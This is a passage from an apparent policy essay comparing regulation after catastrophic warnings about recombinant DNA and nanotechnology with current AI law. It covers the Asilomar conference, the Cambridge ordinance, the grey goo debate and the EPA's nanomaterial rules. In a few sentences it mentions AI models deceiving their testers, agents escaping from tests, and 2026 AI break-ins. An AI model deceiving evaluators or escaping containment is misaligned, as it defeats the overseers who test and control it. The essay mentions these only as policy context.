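If plaintiffs can quote any warning in a complaint, a company's lawyers have a reason to discourage executives from giving warnings. A lawyer might ask Amodei to stop giving a percentage chance of disaster, since he has little to gain in court from doing so. If other executives got the same advice, the public would hear less from some of the people who know most about the systems.

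Talking about solutions can be risky too. A few days after several executives endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, a plaintiff accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Two months later, the nonprofits sued the same companies for refusing to stop. An executive who followed both cases might well conclude that the safest course is to say nothing about the pace of AI development.

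But staying silent is also legally risky. Product liability law can punish a company for failing to warn customers about a danger it knew of, and Florida accuses OpenAI of that. Altman's general remarks about extinction would be a poor defence, because no parent would have learned from them what ChatGPT might say to a depressed teenager. Securities law also limits what a company can leave out of its disclosures, so Anthropic could not safely have omitted the danger of catastrophe from its registration statement just to keep plaintiffs from quoting it.

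The suit against Meta suggests that saying little about AI's dangers gives a developer only limited protection. Zuckerberg's remark is the mildest the nonprofits quote, yet they sued Meta together with the companies whose leaders had predicted much worse.

There is little sign so far that executives have stopped giving warnings. Amodei was still arguing for a power to block models on 7 December, less than four weeks after the nonprofits sued. This is weak evidence, because he was defending a position he was already known for, and no court has yet ordered a company to pay damages on the basis of an executive's warning. A large judgment of that kind might change executives' behaviour much more than a new complaint.

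Companies are more likely to avoid documenting risks internally, where outsiders would not notice. A researcher who finds that a model deceives its testers might report the result by phone instead of in a memo, or a manager might decide not to run the test. Tobacco companies had lawyers oversee sensitive research so they could claim it was confidential legal work. An AI company that did the same could keep warning the public about superintelligence while leaving less evidence about the model it was selling.

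Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring some disclosures. A developer that must report an escaped agent within 72 hours is less free to stay silent because silence seems safer. Protecting whistleblowers helps in the same way.

Lawmakers could also restrict the use of safety information in court. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, partly to avoid discouraging repairs. Federal law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI incident reports might make developers more candid with regulators, but it could deprive an injured person of the best evidence that the developer knew about the danger. A narrower rule could exclude the report but let the victim use the underlying test results and chat logs.

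## Genetic engineering from the 1974 moratorium to the crop lawsuits

Molecular biologists warned the public about their own work half a century before AI executives did. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, and they called the result recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer or antibiotic resistance. Officials, legislators and judges have been responding to the technology ever since, so its history can show what happens to accountability after the first alarm fades, which AI is still too new to show.

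### The moratorium and the Asilomar conference

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and other scientists objected, so he postponed that part of the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment until the hazards were clearer. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside cells. They also proposed an international conference and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, to write guidelines.

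Scientists universally observed the 1974 moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The signatories of the March 2023 letter on AI also asked for a pause but did not get one.

The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Berg chose the guests, and nearly all of the 150 or so participants were molecular biologists. The organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda to focus on laboratory safety. *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (Dworkin, 1978) reports that nobody raised the most basic question, whether scientists should do this research at all. The most vocal scientific opponents stayed away and sent an open letter saying that biologists should not decide such things without the public.

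Dworkin, a law professor, was one of four lawyers at the conference. The organisers left most discussion of law and policy until the last evening, when he told the scientists that they might be liable if their work injured anyone. This was elementary to lawyers, but his audience found it "novel, shocking, and frightening". He advised them to err on the side of overregulating themselves if they wanted to avoid outside control. The people drafting the conference's closing statement worked through most of that night, and several told him the next morning that the legal discussion had greatly influenced it. The prospect of having to compensate victims thus seems to have made the rules stricter before anyone had been injured.

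The statement replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. Only four or five people voted against it, according to Fredrickson (1991), *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. One of them, the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, complained that the organisers were railroading the group.

### Guidelines backed by research grants

An NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended. The full guidelines followed in June 1976. They prohibited some experiments and sorted the rest by risk, as the National Academies' *Biotechnology* explains. Riskier work required more secure laboratories or bacteria so weak that they would struggle to survive outside them.

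The NIH could enforce these rules by withholding money. LeRoy Walters, who later served on the advisory committee, describes a case from 1980 in his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, who was then the NIH's director. Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, had tried an unauthorised genetic treatment on two patients abroad. Fredrickson penalised him through his existing grants and made it harder for him to get new ones for three years. Few scientists could ignore such a threat, because the federal government paid for most of this research.

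Companies that paid for their own recombinant DNA experiments could ignore the NIH's restrictions, as Chira reported in *Red Tape and DNA* in 1978. The NIH also relied heavily on scientists to report their own mistakes. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not certified. They destroyed the clones and started again with an approved carrier, but NIH director Donald Fredrickson learned of the episode only months later, from a journalist.

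### The hearings in Cambridge, Massachusetts

The biologists at Asilomar had hoped to reassure the public. According to Time's *Doomsday*, they instead set off a wave of alarming headlines, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later.

In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a secure laboratory for recombinant DNA work in Cambridge. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who liked to quarrel with Harvard, called a public hearing for 23 June and spoke of Frankenstein. A recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) shows that he told Harvard's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. The hearing was accountability much as Bovens defines it, since the scientists had to explain themselves to a body that could stop their work.

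The city council stopped the riskier experiments for a total of seven months while a review board of eight citizens studied the question. The city manager had rejected a board made up of supporters, opponents and neutral members (City of Cambridge, 1976). The board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some additions, and the council passed an ordinance to that effect in February 1977. Vellucci voted for the ordinance after his proposal for a complete ban failed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

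The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* required laboratories to train their staff and submit a safety manual to a new city committee. These rules were only slightly stricter than the NIH's, but they applied to every institution in the city. A warning about catastrophe had therefore led the city to regulate companies, which the federal guidelines did not cover.

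The ordinance does not seem to have frightened companies away. In 1981 Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biochemist who had defended the research at the 1976 hearings, was representing a biotechnology firm that wanted to open in neighbouring Somerville. He said the firm would follow any guidelines Somerville set, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Somerville Officials Debate DNA Law*. Cambridge Day credits the hearings with leading to Cambridge's later biotechnology boom. Clear rules may have helped, but Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway.

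### The federal bills of 1977 and 1978

Members of Congress proposed extending the guidelines to everyone. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) lists 16 measures from these two years, none of which became law. The table compares two of the main bills with the rules that took effect.

| Measure | Who had to comply | Main powers | Outcome |
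|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Scientists with federal funding | Safety rules and loss of grants | Much looser by the early 1980s |
| Cambridge ordinance, 1977 | Every institution in the city | Safety rules and a city committee | Passed |
| Kennedy's Senate bill, 1977 | All recombinant DNA laboratories | Licences, inspectors and fines of up to $10,000 a day | Never passed |
| House interim bill, 1978 | All recombinant DNA laboratories | Inspection, $5,000 fines and court orders | Never passed |

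Kennedy's bill would have created an independent commission of 11 members, including six non-biologists. *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* (Fields) reports that more than two dozen scientific groups agreed on principles that conflicted with the bill. The microbiologist Harlyn Halvorson, who led much of the opposition, argued that the bill gave laypeople too much authority and that the research had so far proved safer than people had feared.

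Some of the scientists who had raised the alarm joined the opposition. In September 1977 Berg sent a colleague four drafts of a statement on the subject (Berg, 1977). By then he thought his original fear had been premature and that Congress was about to create a costly and unnecessary bureaucracy. In one version he still suggested using an existing public health law to apply the guidelines to everybody, including industry. The government's lawyers later doubted that the law allowed this.

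Universities also wanted a federal law that would override local rules. Harvard, which disliked answering to the city of Cambridge, helped form Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. Chira reports that Harley Staggers, the chairman of a House committee, asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill. Congressional staff found errors in the draft, and another congressman produced a replacement. The episode closely resembles Anthropic's account of how congressional offices asked it for legislative language in 2026.

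The 1978 interim bill would have allowed a stricter local rule only if it was necessary to protect health or the environment. *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo by Zimmerman, a House staff member who worked on the bill, says that universities lobbied hard for strong pre-emption of local rules and environmental groups lobbied against it. Kennedy sided with the local governments. Zimmerman blames the failure of the 1977 bills mainly on their administrative detail, which attracted many amendments, and on scientists who misunderstood the law. Because he supported legislation, he may have underrated the scientists' simpler objection that the danger no longer justified a law.

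### Scientific evidence and scientists' control

Scientists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in most of these experiments, was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria. They reported in 1979 that the DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of 1978, and by about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

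Sheldon Krimsky, who had served on the Cambridge review board, argued in his 1982 book *Genetic Alchemy* that scientists had kept control by defining the problem narrowly. If the only question was whether a bacterium might escape, biologists were the obvious people to answer it, and nobody had to discuss weapons or commercial uses. AlgorithmWatch makes a similar complaint about AI executives.

Susan Wright, a historian of science, traced the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain in her 1994 book *Molecular Politics* and in an essay, *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 2016). In the book, she argued that the evidence left too much uncertain to explain on its own why governments relaxed the rules. She emphasised the influence of leading researchers, a new industry and fear of foreign competition. Britain's advisory group included trade union members who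 represented laboratory workers. British policy differed from American policy for a couple of years, but the two became similar again after 1978.

Walters defends the scientists' caution as sensible, because nobody in 1975 could estimate the risk reliably, and writes that it delayed research by two or three years at most. He also thinks the scientists earned the public's trust by raising a danger before it had hurt anyone. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, likewise credit Asilomar with starting an exceptional era of public discussion about science policy.

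In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The organisers called the meeting "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", which suggests that they saw the first one as an example to follow. But they invited many more people from outside biology and put biological weapons on the agenda, which looks like an admission that Krimsky had a point about how narrow the original was. OODA Loop's *Beneath the Biotech Boom* mentions another limit of the 1975 rules, that scientists designed them for academic research and standards for commercial products came later.

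Neither account is complete. The findings about K-12 were good reasons to relax the rules for experiments that used it, and Wright's argument is stronger for other organisms, which scientists had studied less. But even convincing evidence of safety explains only why the rules became milder, not why companies could choose whether to follow them. Genentech, Eli Lilly and others did submit proposals to the NIH committee voluntarily, and Fredrickson encouraged this until other agencies were ready to take over.

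### Frost, corn and rice

The next dispute was about releasing altered organisms on purpose. Some bacteria help frost form on leaves. Scientists at the University of California removed the gene responsible and wanted to spray the altered bacteria on potato plants to protect them from frost. The NIH approved the experiment in 1983. Fogelman explains in a law article that regulators cannot fully assess the risk of such a release until after it has happened.

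The Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued with several allies. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), a federal appeals court kept the experiment on hold because the NIH had barely considered what would happen if the bacteria spread. The judges relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, a general law that predated recombinant DNA, but refused to stop the NIH from approving other releases. After more review, the scientists sprayed their potatoes with the bacteria in 1987.

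In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. This policy had the Food and Drug Administration, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Agriculture regulate biotechnology products mostly through laws they already enforced. They would judge a product by its characteristics and intended use, not by whether it was made with genetic engineering. Ten years after the NIH guidelines, companies' products now had regulators, but there was still no statute written specifically for the technology.

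The largest payments came from ordinary commercial accidents. In 1998 the EPA allowed farmers to grow StarLink, a modified corn, for animal feed but not for human food, because one of its proteins might cause allergies. Two years later campaigners found traces of it in taco shells, and food companies recalled hundreds of products. Government scientists tested people who had reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that StarLink was responsible. Farmers who grew other corn sued because contamination had cost them sales, and in 2003 they won a settlement of about $110 million. A separate settlement with consumers was worth $9 million.

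In 2006, traces of LibertyLink, a genetically modified rice that regulators had not approved, turned up in the American long-grain harvest. Buyers in Europe and Japan turned away from American rice, and prices fell. Bayer, whose crop division had developed LibertyLink, agreed in 2011 to pay about 11,000 farmers up to $750 million to settle their lawsuits. The Department of Agriculture had investigated but taken no enforcement action, so farmers held the company to account through the courts.

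The farmers could show contaminated grain and lower prices, so no plaintiff had to prove that modified crops might cause a catastrophe. The writers who sued Anthropic could similarly show pirated books. Regulation still helped the farmers, because traces of the modified corn or rice would have hurt sales much less without limits on where those crops could be sold.

### Stricter law in Europe

European scientists attended Asilomar and heard the same warnings, but Europe later adopted much stricter rules. Directives adopted in 1990 required official consent before anyone released a genetically modified organism, whatever its characteristics. In 2001 the EU replaced the directive on releases, and in 2003 it added rules on labelling modified food and tracing it through the supply chain. These measures require more disclosure and checking than American law does, and they give authorities a clear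 power to keep a product off the market.

Mad cow disease, which had damaged Europeans' trust in food regulators during the 1990s, probably influenced Europe's later rules more than Berg's letter did. The letter preceded both the American and the European systems, so it cannot explain the difference between them. Europe's rules also affected American farmers, because the EU's refusal to accept unapproved rice caused some of the losses that Bayer had to pay for.

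### Comparing the case with AI

Catastrophic warnings clearly contributed to the NIH guidelines, which Berg and his colleagues had requested, and to the Cambridge ordinance. On the accountability scale, these rules brought disclosure, outside checking, a power to stop experiments and a kind of penalty, the possible loss of grants. The warnings had much less to do with the compensation that farmers received decades later.

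There is little sign that the early rules protected incumbents from smaller rivals. Secure laboratories were scarce and expensive, which may have favoured rich universities, but start-ups were exempt from the guidelines. The best evidence for Sacks's kind of capture is a 2001 *New York Times* report that executives of Monsanto, a large agricultural company, visited the White House in late 1986 to ask for regulation of their own products. They wanted to reassure the public, but Monsanto could also afford the paperwork more easily than a small seed company could.

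The guidelines removed no existing protections for the public, but the federal bills might have, because they would have limited local rules in exchange for regulating industry. The bills failed, so Cambridge kept its ordinance, but most of the country had no binding rules for private laboratories.

This history therefore partly supports the fear of weak rules. Scientists warned of a disaster, helped write guidelines that their own funder administered, and then fought a law that would have given outsiders more power. But the warnings also brought scrutiny that the scientists had not wanted and could not control, including Vellucci's hearing and Kennedy's bill.

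The first warnings came from academics, who stopped their own experiments. They had some commercial interests. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in 1974, and one of the technique's inventors, Herbert Boyer, co-founded Genentech two years later. But none of the signatories ran a company worth billions of dollars when they published their letter, as several of the AI executives did when they gave their warnings.

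Public money also gave the NIH a power over biologists that governments mostly lack over AI developers. Losing a grant could end a biologist's research, but the threat of losing one would mean little to Anthropic, which gets its money from investors and customers. A government generally needs a statute to impose comparable duties on AI developers, and Congress never managed to pass one for recombinant DNA.

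Within about four years of Berg's letter, experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than he had feared, whereas the AI break-ins of 2026 made many people more worried. Biologists could apply what they learned about K-12 to thousands of experiments because laboratories around the world used the same strain. But AI developers replace their models every few months, so a reassuring test of one model is much weaker evidence that the next is safe.

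## Nanotechnology from fears of self-replicating machines to chemical rules

Leading biologists warned about recombinant DNA, but the best-known warning about nanotechnology came from an outsider. Leading scientists and companies said the self-replicating machines he described were impossible. The word "nanotechnology" covered both these machines and manufactured particles about 1 to 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), which companies were already putting into sunscreens and fabrics. Nobody has built the machines, and the rules that eventually followed apply to the particles.

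### Grey goo and Bill Joy's essay

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by joining molecules in a chosen order. In Drexler's example, each machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself. The number of machines would double 36 times in ten hours, turning one machine into about 69 billion. In less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of raw material first.

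The danger was that self-replicating machines might use living things as raw material. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the "grey goo" scenario.

Science fiction writers took up such ideas, but most other people ignored them until April 2000, when *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could threaten human survival. He pointed out that a machine that copies itself can become many, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He disagreed with Drexler that the danger was manageable and wanted scientists to give up some kinds of research altogether.

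In *Too Little, Too Late?*, Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) counted 183 mentions of nanotechnology in the popular press in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. They think Joy's essay may have contributed as much to this increase as the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large federal research programme that began the same year.

### Drexler against Smalley

The chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, was a leading advocate of federal funding for nanotechnology. In 2001 he argued that assemblers could not work because a machine would need several tiny "fingers" to control a chemical reaction atom by atom. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they held would stick to them.

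*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters between the two men. Drexler replied that his assemblers did not have the fingers Smalley had described. They would hold whole molecules in position and let them react, as enzymes do in living cells. Smalley answered that known enzymes work in water, where steel and silicon crystals could not be made. Drexler then said that his factories would contain no enzymes, only conveyors and positioning devices. Smalley thought this even less plausible, because molecules pushed together usually react in the wrong way.

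Smalley ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently read 30 essays by Texas school students, and nearly half assumed that self-replicating "nanobots" were possible.

The letters did not settle whether assemblers were possible. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that the magazine helped create the controversy by reducing complicated uncertainties to two opposed positions. In their view, this attracted readers and influenced policy and research priorities.

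Bennett and Sarewitz suggest another reason for the scientists' hostility. If runaway replication were possible, Joy would have a strong case for abandoning some research. Scientists found abandoning research unthinkable, so they had to consider replication impossible. Bennett and Sarewitz admit that this is speculation, and it does not show that Smalley's chemistry was wrong. But Smalley had a practical reason to want to end the discussion, since he feared that talk of danger would reduce public support for the field.

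Drexler argued that the possible abuse of nanotechnology made vigorous research by the United States and its allies "imperative". He never asked for a halt, and he compared failure to develop nanotechnology to unilateral disarmament. AI executives who warn of catastrophe while racing to build AI make a similar argument.

### The 2003 Act

Two days after the magazine published the letters, President George W. Bush signed the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years and required several kinds of attention to society:

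- research on ethical, legal and environmental concerns, combined as far as possible with the technical research
- regular public discussions, for example through citizens' panels
- a centre to study the technology's effects on society and recommend ways to prevent problems
- a study by the National Research Council of responsible development, covering self-replicating machines and their release into nature

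The Act also mentions artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity" as a concern to consider. According to Bennett and Sarewitz, that wording reflected the worries of one member of Congress.

They consider the social provisions a response to the public debate that began around the time of Joy's essay. But the nanotechnology programme also copied the Human Genome Project, which had paid for research on its social effects since about 1990. Senate staff also wanted a national centre, partly because they thought the University of South Carolina, in the home state of their committee's senior Democrat, could win the money for it.

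The Act placed no duties on manufacturers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the agency most likely to regulate them, was to receive only $24.8 million, less than 0.7% of the total funding. Fisher and Mahajan (2006) report in *Contradictory intent?* that a House committee rejected an amendment reserving at least 5% of the funds for research on social and ethical effects. They could not tell whether Congress wanted such research to influence the technology or merely to calm the public.

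Industry also wanted to distance itself from Drexler's ideas. The New Atlantis (2004) reports that the lobbyist Mark Modzelewski dismissed them as "fantasies", although politicians thought they were investing in that vision. The House bill had called for a study of "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's name for his project, but the final Act called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists already used.

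### From robots to particles

In January 2003 the ETC Group, a small organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. The group had criticised nanotechnology since 1999, mainly over who would benefit and what the particles might do to health and the environment. *When small is not always beautiful* also describes campaigners who wanted a global moratorium because they feared damage to human cells.

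Fisher and Mahajan think ETC's report may have prompted Prince Charles to express concern about nanotechnology that spring. A member of the expert group that later studied the subject recalled in Physics World that the prince's intervention produced "banner headlines" about grey goo. The prince later wrote that he had never used the term "grey goo" and did not believe the scenario.

In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. The campaign group Corporate Watch (2004) suspected that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, wanted to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare the technology safe. The two academies did not declare it safe in the workshop report they published in November 2003. Many participants thought self-replicating robots were probably impossible, but some experts wanted more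 research on the hazards of nanotubes and other particles, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003).

The final report, in July 2004, also set grey goo aside and concentrated on free particles that people might inhale or absorb. A substance can behave differently as very small particles, partly because they have much more surface area for their weight, so tests on the ordinary form may not reveal the danger. The Register's *Scientists call for nanotech caution* (2004) reports that the two academies wanted British and European law to treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, which would have to pass safety tests. They also wanted to ban free nanoparticles from uses such as cleaning polluted ground until researchers knew more.

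Drexler was also moving away from the grey goo scenario. In June 2004 he co-wrote a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines, and in *You have been 'grey gooed'* he called the scenario "an obsolete distraction". He still feared that people would use nanotechnology to make weapons.

### The EPA's voluntary programme

The academies' proposal about new chemicals was especially important under American law, because the EPA could impose conditions on a new chemical before a company made it in quantity. The agency decided whether a chemical was new by its molecular identity, not by the size of its particles. Carbon nanotubes counted as new, so the agency could require respirators, safety tests and limits on releases, but tiny particles of titanium dioxide usually counted as an existing chemical because larger particles had been on sale for decades.

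To learn about such materials, the agency launched a voluntary scheme in January 2008, which it described in *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008). The basic part asked companies for information they already had, and the "in-depth" part asked them to help produce new test data. Officials approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations.

EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) states that by 8 December 2008, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to join the in-depth part of the program. Very few submissions included toxicity studies. About 90% of the nanomaterials probably on the market had not appeared in any submission. That figure is approximate because the agency took its list of products from two incomplete databases, which included some materials outside its legal authority. A similar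 British scheme had received only 11 submissions in more than two years.

The EPA nevertheless called its programme successful so far because it had learned how companies used and handled some materials. It also concluded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test" their products. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) assessed the programme more bluntly.

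### Rules that companies had to follow

In December 2006, without waiting for the EPA, Berkeley, California, added nanomaterials to an existing law on hazardous materials, becoming the first American city to regulate them. Other binding rules came later.

| Rule | In force from | What companies must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley ordinance | 2006 | Report the particles they handle, what they know about toxicity, and their safety measures | Covers one city and requires no new tests |
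| French register | 2013 | Declare each year what they make, import or distribute, from 100 grams upwards | Requires no new toxicity tests |
| EU cosmetics rules | 2013 | Label nanomaterials and notify the Commission before selling most products that contain them | Cover only cosmetics |
| EPA reporting rule | 2017 | Report once on production, uses, exposure and existing safety data | Requires no new tests and exempts small companies |
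| EU rules on nanoforms | 2020 | Supply safety information on the nanoscale forms of a chemical | Generally apply only from one tonne a year |

France's experience suggests that mandatory reporting makes a large difference. A company that fails to declare its materials can be fined up to €3,000, with further daily penalties. Although these sums are small, more than 900 organisations declared about 500,000 tonnes in the first year. The count includes distributors and many long-established powders, so it is not directly comparable with the EPA's 29 participants, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain all of it.

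The EU's 2020 rules go furthest, because they can require companies to produce new safety data on "nanoforms", which are versions of a chemical made up largely of particles between 1 and 100 nanometres across. Under the EU's general chemicals law, a company cannot sell a substance without supplying the required information. The EU thus came close to what the two academies had recommended 16 years earlier.

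### Nanosilver in court

Silver kills microbes, so American law treats silver particles in antibacterial clothing as a pesticide. A manufacturer needs the EPA's approval, but the agency can grant it conditionally, letting the company sell the product while completing some of the safety tests. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged two of these conditional approvals in the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court.

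The 2013 case concerned a fabric treatment made by the Swiss company HeiQ. EPA scientists had divided the dose that seemed harmless in animal studies by the dose a small child might get from the fabric. Under the agency's rule, a result of 1,000 or less was a reason for concern. The result for one combination of exposures was exactly 1,000, but the agency had found no reason for concern. The court set aside that part of the approval but rejected the group's argument that the agency should have based its estimate on infants instead of three-year-olds.

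In 2017 the court cancelled the approval of another product, from the company Nanosilva. The EPA had said the product would serve the public interest because it used less silver than older treatments. But total silver use would fall only if manufacturers replaced those treatments and did not also add nanosilver to products that had never contained silver. The judges found no substantial evidence that manufacturers would avoid such new uses.

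The judges in both cases applied a pesticide law from 1947, and neither ruling depended on fear of grey goo. The judges in the frost bacteria case had similarly relied on a general environmental statute.

### Did grey goo delay the rules?

The extreme scenario may have delayed rules on particles by making all concern about nanotechnology look foolish. The publisher of Drexler's 2004 paper said in *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) that fear of grey goo had "long hampered rational public debate". Kaplan and Radin's account gives this view some support, since a quarrel between two extreme positions leaves little room for toxicologists' questions about products such as sunscreen.

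David Berube, a communication scholar who wrote *Nano-Hype* (2006), criticised both promoters and alarmists for exaggerating. Fisher and Mahajan cite his earlier argument that nanotechnology shared features with older technologies whose risks the public had exaggerated. If he was right, officials had reason to fear a public backlash even without Drexler.

Grey goo probably did not discredit concern about particles, since the British experts rejected the robots but still asked for tougher rules on the particles. Bennett and Sarewitz wrote in 2005 that scientists had already driven the scenario out of most mainstream discussion, yet the EPA took another 12 years to require reports. The agency's choice of a voluntary scheme, its definition of a new chemical and the lack of toxicity data explain that delay better than grey goo does.

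The opposite view is that fears of grey goo brought money and attention to the study of ordinary toxicity. The evidence that they brought attention is fairly good. The British government commissioned its study within weeks of the grey goo headlines, and the study made particle safety a prominent issue. But Britain had also just been through a bitter dispute over genetically modified food, which would have made ministers nervous anyway.

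The evidence about money is weaker. Bennett and Sarewitz estimate that research on social effects received less than 0.4% of federal nanotechnology spending in the programme's first four years, compared with 5% in the Human Genome Project. Federal spending on health and environmental research grew from about $35 million in 2005 to about $90 million in 2010, but by then scientists had more direct reasons for concern, such as a 2008 report that long carbon nanotubes injected into mice caused inflammation similar to that from asbestos.

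Smalley's fear that the warnings would cost the field its funding proved wrong. According to Fisher and Mahajan, federal support rose from $270 million in 2000, the year of Joy's essay, to $960 million in 2004.

### Comparing the case with AI

Warnings of catastrophe probably contributed to the 2003 Act's social provisions and to the British study, but there is little sign that they led to the binding rules. Those rules mainly required disclosure, though they also provided for some outside checking and a power to keep products off the market. None created a new right to compensation.

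Small rivals did not bear most of the burden. The EPA exempted most companies with sales below $11 million from its 2017 rule, and Scientific American's *EPA set to study nanotech safety* reports that large firms such as BASF and General Electric had taken part in the voluntary programme. France's low threshold does cover small firms, and the companies that lost their approvals in court were much smaller than BASF, but the Natural Resources Defense Council brought those cases, not a larger competitor. The public does not seem to have lost any existing protection in exchange for the new rules.

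The most important difference from AI is that nanotechnology's leading scientists and companies denied the catastrophe, while the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic predict one. Nanotechnology companies still got years of voluntary reporting and mild disclosure rules. An industry can evidently get weak regulation without warning of catastrophe, so critics cannot assume that AI leaders' warnings explain the weak parts of AI law.

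Nanotechnology also had no incident like the break-in at Hugging Face. In 2006 about 100 people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, but government scientists found that it contained no nanoparticles. Without a serious accident, legislators had little reason to hurry.

Drexler's machines and the particles in sunscreen also shared almost nothing but a name. A toxicologist could study the particles without learning anything about runaway replication, so rules on one danger did little to control the other. But an AI company may train both a chatbot that talks to a teenager and an agent that escapes from a test, sometimes using the same model. An inspector with access to that company could investigate both, if the law allowed it.
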